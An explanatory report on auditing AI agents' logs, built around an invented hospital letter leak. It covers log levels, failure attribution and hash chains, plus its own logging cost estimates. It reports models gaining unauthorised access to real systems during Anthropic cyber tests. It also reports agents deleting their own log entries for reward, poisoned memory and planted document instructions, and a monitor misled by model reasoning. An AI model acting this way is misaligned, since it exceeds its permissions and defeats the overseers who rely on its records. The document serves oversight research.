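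They tested this on the output of teams of four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered and true segments overlapped by 81–84%, measured as the text they shared divided by all the text either covered. The method scored 0.91–0.95 on recovering which agent's text followed which, where 1 is a perfect match. The language models GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, assigned at most about a third of the tokens correctly. Existing watermarking methods that the researchers adapted for this task reached 74–84%.

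They also used Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the agent and the step at fault. They damaged the transcripts by either removing the agents' names or shuffling and merging their turns. Then they asked a model to find the fault using three procedures: reading the whole transcript at once, going step by step, or repeatedly halving it. The ranges in the table cover the three procedures.

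| Transcript | Right agent, without signals | Right agent, with signals | Right step, without signals | Right step, with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% | 13–26% | 10–24% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% | 3–10% | 4–15% |
| Turns shuffled or merged | 25–34% | 35–37% | 2–14% | 2–19% |

The rise from almost nothing to 22–24% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can hardly name the responsible agent in a transcript without names, and restoring even some of them was bound to help. The step scores improved much less, and most answers were still wrong even with the signals.

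The method also requires every agent to cooperate and to use its key while writing. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. For A's letter, the method could perhaps show that the hospital's drafting agent wrote the stray sentence and a separate formatting agent wrote the heading. It couldn't show that the sentence came from B's document, because the signal identifies the writer, not what the writer read. *Auditable Agents* describes the same limit, since no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace in what survives.

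### Five logs and six kinds of misbehaviour

A hospital choosing a log in advance has roughly five levels of detail to pick from:

- A session log records the user, the agent, the time and the tools that ran, as Solace's does.
- A citation log lists the sources that the agent's answer cites.
- A retrieval log lists the identifier of every record the data store handed over.
- A context log keeps everything the model received at each call, with the version of each document.
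- A full trace adds what the model wrote each time, and every tool call with its arguments (what the agent asked for) and its results.

The table shows whether each log would let an investigator establish that an agent had misbehaved in a particular way.

| Misbehaviour | Session log | Citation log | Retrieval log | Context log | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record without need | No | No | Yes, if it links each retrieval to the user's request | Only if the record reached the model | Yes |
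| Leaking a record into an output | No | Only if the agent cited the record | It gives a list of suspects | It shows the text the model had | It also shows what the agent sent, and to whom |
| Obeying an instruction planted in a document | At most, it shows that an unexpected tool ran | Rarely | Only if the document hasn't changed since | It shows the instruction, but perhaps not the agent's response | Yes |
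| Ignoring a warning that the model had read | No | No | It shows that the software fetched the warning | Yes, if compared with the output | Yes |
| Learning from search results alone | No | No | No | Yes, if the results entered the context | Yes |
| Reusing stored memory or another agent's summary | No | No | It shows the original retrieval, with no link to the later run | It shows the reused text, but not its origin | Only if it links the runs |

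More detail generally helps, but the context log is worse than the less detailed retrieval log at showing that an agent read a record it didn't need. For example, C appears in the retrieval log but not in the context log. A full trace could also omit her if the software recorded tool results only when they reached the model.

Who is at fault can depend on whether the model received a warning or the software only fetched it. Suppose B's document opens with a banner forbidding anyone to send it outside the hospital. If the banner was in the context, the model had the warning and wrote the letter anyway. The retrieval log would be identical if the software had cut off the top of the document to save space, but then the model never had the warning, and the hospital should repair the software.

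Recording the document version matters most when somebody has a reason to change the evidence. An attacker who plants an instruction in a shared file can delete it the next day, and an investigator who follows the logged identifier will then find a harmless document. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) proposes tying each claim in an agent's answer to an ordered list of its evidence, the version of the source, and what the agent was able to access at the time. A claim's record passes only if software can rebuild every part of it from the stored evidence and the parts agree.

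Even a full trace doesn't prove that the model used a document it received, though it preserves what a later test would need.

### Different faults behind the same letter

The complaint about A's letter could have several causes, and the hospital would have to fix a different thing for each.

| What went wrong | What the investigator needs | Least detailed log that has it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot to limit its search to patient A | The search request | Full trace |
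| The agent limited its search to A, but the index returned B's document anyway | The search request and its results | Full trace |
| Staff had filed B's document under A's name, and corrected this a day later | The document as it stood during the run | Context log |
| A planted instruction told the agent to include the detail | The text of every document the model received | Context log |
| The detail came from a note that the agent had saved in an earlier run | The note, and the run that produced it | Full trace with links between runs |

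A retrieval log can lead the hospital to B's document, which may be enough to decide whom to notify, but it doesn't explain any of these faults by itself. If the hospital concluded only that the agent had fetched the wrong document, it might rewrite the agent's instructions when the fault was in the index.

The tool's arguments are the only direct evidence of whether the mistake came from the agent or the index. They are also short, since a search request might take up one line while the documents it finds run to many pages.

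The agent did nothing wrong in the case of the misfiled document. It asked for A's records and received what the hospital had labelled as A's. An investigator who looked only at the corrected file would see an agent reading B's record while writing about A, and would probably blame the agent.

### When the information comes from an earlier run or another agent

An agent with stored memory can leak information days or months after retrieving it. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads B's record and saves the note "Ward 3 patient, stopped blood thinner because of kidney trouble." On Thursday it loads the note while drafting A's letter and mistakenly assumes the note is about A. Thursday's retrieval log would contain no document about B. The context log would contain the note, but the note doesn't name B or the record it came from.

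To trace it, the investigator needs a log entry, made when the agent saved the note, that identifies Monday's run and the documents then in the model's context. The hospital also has to keep Monday's log for as long as anyone might use the note. If it deletes logs after 180 days but lets the agent keep its memory indefinitely, the agent will eventually rely on notes whose origin nobody can establish.

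An agent's memory can preserve bad instructions as well as private facts. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, which analyses the risks of the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw and similar agents, Li, Li and Li (2026) describe how poisoned notes or saved state can influence an agent's later planning and keep unsafe instructions active across turns. They also warn that text controlled by an attacker can distort logs and remain in long-term storage, where later sessions may pick it up. Their design paper includes no experiments measuring how often this happens. Nian and colleagues report an example from a scan of OpenClaw, in which one of its skills (add-on packages of instructions) contained an instruction to modify the agent's long-term memory file.

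This can also happen without an attacker. Nian and colleagues cite research in which an agent served several users from one shared memory and applied material from one user to another. If the hospital's nurses share an agent, the investigator needs to look beyond the session of the nurse who asked for A's letter.

Teams of agents create a similar gap within a single run. A main agent might ask a search agent for A's history and get back a paragraph that includes B's detail. The main agent's context contains the detail but not B's document, and its log might show no retrieval. The hospital would have to keep the search agent's context too, and record which request produced the paragraph.

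Nian and colleagues measure this as the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain of responsibility, from the program that performed the action back to the person who started it. In one of their examples, an agent delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent uses another company's skill, which calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who assigned the task or how the agent came to select the skill. Aegis, a logging tool from the same research group, also records the agent that made a call but not the full chain of delegation above it.

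### A complete trace still has to be interpreted

Researchers have tested how well language models can find the decisive mistake in a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this mistake as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Naming the agent that made the mistake is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

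The usual test, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from two agent systems using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *DeFA* (October 2026) reported results on all 184 for a standard method that goes through each run step by step. The method identified the right agent in 41–47% of runs, depending on which model read the run. It found the exact step in 22–27% and came within three steps of it in 59–61%. An answer that close could still save an investigator a lot of reading in a hundred-step run.

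Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21% of the dataset's runs impossible to diagnose reliably. They built a new collection of 220 failed runs that also includes each agent's full input, its tool calls, and information about the system, such as the task and the agents' instructions. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part mattered.

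| What the model that looks for the fault can use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The trace without information about the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| The trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The trace without either | 54% | 17% |
| The full trace, plus the ability to rerun parts of it | 67% | 33% |

These results are the most direct evidence here for keeping a model's context in the logs. Removing the agents' inputs made failures harder to trace than removing the information about the system did, mostly because it was harder to find the step where the failure occurred. With only a log of outputs, an investigator can often tell which agent failed but is much less able to identify the step.

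Even with the full log and the correct answer to the original task, the model found the step where the agent went wrong in fewer than a third of runs. Without the correct answer, it found the step in 26% of runs. A hospital would usually have to investigate without that answer, since nobody has a correct version of the discharge summary to compare with.

The scores look worse than they are because current models are far more capable than the ones Chen and colleagues compared, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The right answer is also partly a matter of judgement. Before discussing the unclear cases, the experts who labelled the runs had an agreement score of 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) no longer looks for a single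 decisive step and allows for several steps in a run that contributed to the failure.

This definition can put the blame on an unexpected step. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if one agent makes a mistake and a second agent fails to catch it when that was its job, the decisive failure is the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the hospital had a program that checked each letter for other patients' details, and it missed B's, the rule would attribute the leak to that program and not to the search that fetched B's document, though the hospital would want to fix both.

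Who&When Pro, a newer collection, avoids arguments about the right answer by using failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that the error caused to fail, which left 12,326. Inserted errors may be tidier than natural ones, though, and a leak differs from a wrong answer because an investigator of A's letter already knows which sentence is wrong and can search the trace for its words. AgentTracer's success at locating planted instructions also suggests that finding a cause is easier when there is a suspicious action to start from.

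### What Anthropic could establish from full transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had far better records than most organisations would have. According to each test's instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's detailed assessment, published on September 9, covers four incidents and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

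The investigators relied mainly on transcripts of the models' actions, the results those actions returned, and the reasoning the models wrote. From these they could reconstruct the order of events and see what information each model had at each point. They needed the tool calls and results to find the runs at all, because according to the instructions no connection existed. A session log would have shown only that a model had spent a day working on a test.

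The transcripts did not settle what the models believed. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), said that Claude had believed the systems it reached were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic withdrew its confident claims about Claude's beliefs, saying it should not have made them "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now also attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

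The evidence for the change came partly from comparing the model's reasoning with the tool results. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, clearly labelled what it found as signs of the real internet for only 1% of its actions. The investigators then showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The investigators could not have made this comparison from a log that kept the reasoning but not the tool results.

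They also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs. A plain statement that the target was real did stop it from carrying out its original plan. So the model's stated belief influenced its actions less than its reasoning suggested, although an edited replay can't fully reproduce the original conditions.

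The model gave inconsistent answers when asked afterwards. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply. The software also replaced older parts of the context with a summary, and after the second replacement, the share of answers that acknowledged real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40%. An investigator with only the final context could have formed quite a different impression of the run.

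Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which a customer usually can't do. The tools it used gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it hadn't written down. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. This gives the hospital a reason to write rules about what an agent retrieves and sends, which a log can show, rather than about what it intended.

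A transcript also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. In another incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign in July, but when the investigators later replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

More detail even made one automated reviewer less accurate. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitoring system that uses another Claude model, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the reasoning helped with the research model's transcript, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. It makes sense to keep the reasoning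 in the log, but also have someone review the actions without it.

Good transcripts also didn't help until somebody looked at them. The July review covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that has agreed to conduct its own investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

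Even then, the September assessment got some simple facts wrong. A day after publishing it, Anthropic corrected its statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to get into several but had entered only one.

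## Who should write the log, and how can its completeness be checked?

An investigator who relies on a trace of the discharge summary run has to trust the program that wrote the trace, which could be the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent), the hospital's data store, or a gateway that carries traffic between them. These programs can record different stages, and a program that makes a mistake may also leave it out of its own log.

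### Which stages can each writer record?

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own account of the text it received | Everything the harness searched or discarded first |
| The harness | Its searches and retrievals, entry into context, and the tool calls it carries out | Anything that happens outside it |
| The data store | Search matches and retrieval | What happens to a document afterwards |
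| A gateway in front of the tools | Searches, retrievals and emails that pass through it | Entry into context, unless it also carries the model's traffic |

The model is the least reliable writer of the log. It never received C's document, so it couldn't have listed that document, and it can misreport what it did receive. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), agents have deleted their own log entries when asked to, and without being asked when deleting them raised their reward.

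Copilot's log entries once depended on the agent's answer. The data store's entry is recorded regardless of the answer, but it can't show whether the harness passed the document to the model.

The harness assembles the context, so it is the obvious place to record what entered it, but it doesn't have to be the only one. A proxy between the harness and the model can copy each message, and the company that runs the model can keep its own copy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and all their tools, and optionally in front of the model. The gateway logs every call with a trace identifier and the decision to allow or refuse it. The hospital would also need the gateway to log the results, because otherwise the log wouldn't show that a search about A had returned C's document.

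No component directly observes use, so an investigator still has to estimate it afterwards.

In practice, the harness usually writes the only record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. They found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A second model agreed on 15 and gave the other partial credit. Pirch and colleagues found that three of four widely used open-source agents had no system logging and the fourth had only partial logging.

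### Why can an unaltered log still be incomplete?

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | What it adds | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link protects the individual entries |
| Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Somebody can rebuild the whole chain, if no outsider holds a copy of the latest hash |
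| Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | The writer can sign a false entry |

In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from its own content and the previous entry's code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, computes it from the previous code, a sequence number and the new content. A toy version can use simple arithmetic. Give each log entry a number, multiply the previous code by 10, add the entry's number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

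| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a document about A | 12 | (10 × 0 + 12) mod 97 | 12 |
| Retrieved the document about B | 31 | (10 × 12 + 31) mod 97 | 54 |
| Retrieved the document about C | 45 | (10 × 54 + 45) mod 97 | 3 |
| Emailed the clinic | 60 | (10 × 3 + 60) mod 97 | 90 |

Suppose somebody later changes B's number from 31 to 14. The second code should now be 37, so the stored 54 gives the change away. They could recalculate every later code as well, but the chain would then end in 39, and an auditor who had saved the original 90 would notice. (It is easy to find two entries with the same code under this formula. Real hash functions make that practically impossible.)

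If the harness never recorded the retrieval of B's document, the codes would be 12, 68 and 61. Every link would be correct, and the last code would match the 61 the auditor saved. The chain would show that nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it, but it would not reveal the missing retrieval.

Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain. In a short test, the log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) revealed changes to entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded the chain's expected length. A saved copy of the last code would reveal these deletions, but not entries that were never written.

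Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Careful reading may not help much either. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 check whether each record was faithful, it flagged seven of the 14 with a missing reply, but also five of 13 faithful ones.

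Logs also lose entries without anyone tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from this or a similar cause in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. They noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

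Faults in the recorder can have the same effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. Many recorders "fail open", meaning the agent keeps working when logging fails. The alternative is to "fail closed" and block any action the software can't record. A hospital could reasonably fail closed for sending letters, where a delay usually does little harm, but fail open for retrieving patient records, which a doctor may need in an emergency.

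Another precaution, suggested in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), is to write one entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes. A crash between the two then leaves a first entry without a second. Like sequence numbers, this works only for calls that pass through the recorder. *Mandato* (2026) plans a test that deliberately interrupts the logging software and measures what share of the calls observed elsewhere also appear in its log. The target is 100%, but the paper reports no results yet.

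### How long does checking and recording an action take?

Nian and colleagues argue that software can check and record an agent's actions before they run, citing the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds reported in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). The software described in that paper intercepts each tool call, scans it for signs of an attack and compares it with the organisation's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision in a signed hash chain.

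In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, the delay was under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, the 15 actions in the discharge summary run would take about an eighth of a second longer. A nurse would hardly notice this, since a single call to a model can take between one and 30 seconds.

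The conditions were favourable, though, and a gateway in another building or another company's data centre would add network time. A call that the tool holds for human approval can wait up to five minutes, and the tool wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The tool also doesn't cover calls that bypass its client software.

The measurement steps that Yuan and colleagues list don't include signing or storing the record. Signing should add little time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds for updating a hash chain, and *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core. Storage could add more time if the log fails closed, because each action then has to wait for its entry to reach the disk. *Authenticated Workflows* avoids this wait by writing its log in the background,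 and the 8.3 milliseconds may not include it.

### Checking a claim about an agent's emails

Since a log can't prove its own completeness, an auditor has to compare it with something else. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extend Nian and colleagues' framework from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". To make a claim auditable, an organisation has to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

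- the policy and its version
- the actions and period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that any action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every relevant action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

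Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the policy, a signed-in person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, specifying the recipient and the exact file. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. The claim is that every such email in March complied with the policy.

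| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings only | The claim is undecidable | Settings show what the agent could send, not what it sent |
| All three logs agree about an email, and the server's log includes the approval | That email complied | Three separate writers confirm it |
| Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The claim is contradicted | The click was not an approval from the server |
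| The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | That email is undecidable | An approval may have existed |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable | Others could have used the same account |

The third row alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. To support the claim, the auditor would need a match for every email the gateway delivered in March. Even with all the records, the auditor couldn't tell what the person who clicked "confirm" understood.

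Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for a verdict of "supported":

1. Evidence from outside the agent's own log must rule out unrecorded violations.
2. If the policy requires approval, an independent record must show that a person approved the action with its specific details, such as the recipient.
3. The auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because a valid signature or hash chain says nothing about missing entries.

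The proof compares two versions of March. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails. In the second, it also sent a fourth without approval and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

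The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. Dai and colleagues' experiments show that a harness can be made to invent entries, so a real auditor should check for those too. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real records, but the verdict "undecidable" is useful because it stops an organisation from treating a missing record as proof that nothing went wrong. If the missing record concerned a possible health-data breach, the hospital would generally have to prove its case under HIPAA.

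### Can the same check work for documents?

Zhao and colleagues' example concerns emails, which leave the organisation through a gateway. A hospital could use the same kind of check for documents that an agent reads. For the discharge summary, the claim might be that the harness either gave each document it retrieved to the model or discarded it without sending it anywhere else.

The data store's log lists 12 documents and the context log lists eight. The auditor first matches them by document, version and run. This leaves four to explain, three about A and the one about C. Suppose the harness recorded dropping three of them after reranking but has no entry for the fourth:

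| Documents | In data store's log? | In context log? | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 about A, 1 about B | Yes | Yes | None needed | Matched |
| 2 about A, 1 about C | Yes | No | The harness logged dropping them, and the gateway sent their text only to the reranking model | Explained |
| 1 about A | Yes | No | None | Undecidable |

The harness may have cut the last document to save space, or a program may have copied a value from it into A's record. The auditor can't tell, so the whole claim can't be settled until the hospital finds another record. The records for C's document are better, but they show that its text went nowhere else only if all outgoing traffic passed through the gateway.

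The auditor should also look for documents that entered the context but don't appear in the data store's log. The harness may have loaded such a document from a saved note or a cache, or the nurse may have attached it. It could also have come from a separate search index, in which case the auditor needs that index's log.

A match doesn't mean that the agent should have read the document. B's document passes this check because it appears in both logs. The hospital needs a second claim, such as "The agent retrieves only records about the patient in the request." The single entry for B contradicts that claim, provided the log shows which run the entry belongs to.

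Matching takes more than comparing two lists if the context contains only extracts, because the hash of a whole document won't match the hash of one paragraph. The harness therefore needs to keep the document's identifier attached to each extract, including any that a program filters or a sub-agent summarises.

If two logs record the same kind of event and each sometimes loses entries, the auditor can estimate how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one log has n₁ events, the other has n₂, and m appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is:

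N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the data store recorded 90 retrievals and the gateway 80, with 72 in both. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together the logs contain 98 different retrievals, so about two are missing from both. The data store's log and the context log wouldn't work, because a document that the harness discards is absent from the context log even though no entry was lost.

The simple formula assumes that the logs lose entries independently. If a shared outage made both lose the same entries, the estimate would be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* reports tests in which the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers. This fell to 19% when the chance of losing an entry depended on the action.

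The method worked on real telemetry mainly because the researchers also had a record of what had changed by the end of the run. Without that record, the method's range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Such a record would probably help little in a hospital trying to count missing retrievals, because reading a document usually changes nothing. It makes more sense to have the data store log every retrieval than to estimate the gaps later.

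### Whose identity should the log record?

To match the 12 retrievals to this run, the auditor has to know which program made them. Software often logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the discharge summary agent shares an account with a scheduling agent and the overnight indexing job. The data store's log would show that the account read C's document, but not which of the three programs did it. The fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' case is undecidable for the same reason.

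Giving each agent its own account isn't enough, because one agent may work for 50 nurses in a morning and the account wouldn't show which nurse each access was for. Having the agent use a nurse's account is no better, because the log would then name her but not the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that agents run as short-lived, replaceable software, so a system has to verify the running program and link it to the person or organisation it acts for. AIMS, a 2026 draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires audit entries to identify both the agent and anyone it represents.

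*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority that one party passes to another. The nurse may have permission to read every record on her ward. If the agent inherits all of that permission, the data store will treat the retrieval of B's document as authorised. If the hospital passes on permission to read only A's records, the data store can refuse the request. The log should therefore record the limits of the agent's permission as well as who it was acting for.

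A request can pass through several agents. If the summary agent asks a search agent for A's history, the data store deals only with the search agent. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, would have the software record each handover, including who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits. Nobody later in the chain could remove or reorder the earlier names. A shared identifier would link these records to the nurse's request and the data store's entries.

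In this design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it, so an auditor has the kind of second record that Zhao and colleagues require. If the agent runs on a schedule with no nurse involved, the chain should start with whoever set up the schedule. Both IETF documents are drafts, and neither is binding on hospitals.

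### Recording outside the agents' influence

Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD for cases in which agents know that somebody may investigate them, or in which part of the logging system is itself dishonest. It places recording programs, which they call witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass in order to act:

- a call to a model
- a tool call
- a message to another agent
- a write to memory
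- a handover of authority

The witnesses are not agents, and the text they record can't instruct them. They keep their signing keys in a protected environment that the agents can't reach. Each witness numbers the entries on its channel, links them in a hash chain, and continuously publishes a code for the log to an outside append-only record. If entry 9 arrives directly after entry 7, the system raises an alarm immediately.

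An action that avoids all five points leaves no gap in the numbers. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish, before the agents start work, a signed list of the channels it records and the known channels it doesn't. An investigator could then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence the hospital never planned to collect.

They also limit what an investigator may conclude from the evidence. A sealed log from one witness supports a description of what that witness recorded. A claim about causes needs tests that rerun events with something removed. Naming a responsible person or organisation also requires independent witnesses controlled by different organisations. The hospital's own log could show that the agent fetched B's document but wouldn't be enough to blame the company that supplied the model.

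HANSARD is an untested design, but Dai and colleagues have tested a simpler version of the idea. They recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the processes the agent started and the files it changed. Software then checked this outside record and the harness's own log against each other.

Comparison with the outside record exposed all 28 of the omissions and inventions that aider's hash chain had missed. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The software found 64 of 66 altered records, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The harnesses could reach the model only through the recording proxy. Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the outside record exactly. A hospital that investigates its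 own agent could use such copies to show that it hadn't rewritten the evidence.

Recording only the model's traffic wasn't enough to detect when the harness gave the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model received it. The traffic log contained only the false result, but the record of processes showed the change in all 11 cases. If the hospital's harness had altered B's document before the model received it, the context log would contain the altered text, and the investigator would need the data store's copy to notice the change.

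These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with no patient database. Dai and colleagues didn't test HANSARD's witnesses for memory, messages between agents or handovers of authority. The hospital would need those witnesses to trace a detail from an earlier run or another agent. Their method also misses the last tool result in a run, because that result never goes back to the model. In the discharge summary run, that could be the email tool's report that it had delivered the letter, so the hospital would need the mail server's log to confirm delivery.

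## What does more detailed logging cost?

Storage is the least expensive part of keeping every record an investigator might want. A hospital also has to protect the records, hand them over when a court asks, and find someone to read them.

### How many entries would there be?

Suppose 500 staff each ask the agent for something five times a day. Kiteworks' *Is an AI Retrieving a Document a Recordable Data Access Event?*, a page from a company that sells this kind of logging, estimates that one request can retrieve 10 to 50 documents. That seems plausible, since the discharge summary agent fetched 12. With one entry per retrieval, the daily total is:

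500 × 5 × 10 = 25,000 entries at the low end

500 × 5 × 50 = 125,000 entries at the high end

Clinicians can open far fewer documents than this. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) examined the logs of 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic and found that the ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit (*Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*).

### How much space would the log take?

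Log entries that hold identifiers instead of text take up little space. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, records containing identifiers, hashes and trust labels averaged 524 bytes. At that size, the hospital's retrieval log would grow by 13 to 66 MB a day, so a year of entries would fit on a phone.

Full traces are much larger, and their size is harder to predict. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, traced eight agent applications for tasks such as coding and research. The traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27 MB. Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what eight agent frameworks left on disk after answering questions about 600 KB of documents. One framework kept nothing, and the others kept between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task. They also examined a supply-chain system in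 everyday use, where the median task left 715 KB but a tenth of tasks left more than about 81 MB. The operator's figures imply an average of about 56 MB per task.

Much of this is repetition. Each model call includes the earlier messages, so a log that saves every context saves the first document many times. If each of n calls adds k kilobytes, the saved contexts add up to:

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

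With 20 calls that each add 10 KB, the log holds 2,100 KB, of which only 200 KB is distinct. Yu and colleagues tested storing each block of text once and replacing every copy with the block's hash. This shrank the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and their software could still rebuild each agent's history as fully as before.

| What the hospital keeps | Average size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
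| Identifiers and hashes for each retrieval | 524 bytes per entry | 13–66 MB | 5–24 GB |
| Full history, with repeated text stored once | 0.06–0.50 MB per request | 0.15–1.3 GB | 55–456 GB |
| Full history, as the frameworks save it | 0.33–5.10 MB per request | 0.8–13 GB | 0.3–4.7 TB |
| Traces like those of the eight applications | 4.6 MB per request | 12 GB | 4.2 TB |
| Traces like the supply-chain system's | 56 MB per request | 140 GB | 51 TB |

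None of these estimates comes from a hospital, and the last three rows show how much the totals depend on the software. Still, an organisation that stores medical scans could store even the largest total. Logs of agents that work by looking at a screen take more storage, because the images are large and the software can't fetch an old screen again. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand recorded steps with screenshots would take hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for text records.

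Logging also takes little time. Tracing added 0.1% to request time in Wang and colleagues' tests, and Nian and colleagues cite a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action for software that also checks each action before it runs.

### Another copy of the patients' notes

The hospital already keeps its patients' notes in the record system and the agent's search index. A log of full contexts would be a third copy. At 2,500 requests a day, it would hold 450,000 runs after 180 days, or nine for every patient in the index. An intruder who copied the log would probably get information about most of those patients, and HIPAA would presume a breach. The log might be easier for the intruder to use than the original files, because the agent has already picked out the most relevant passages.

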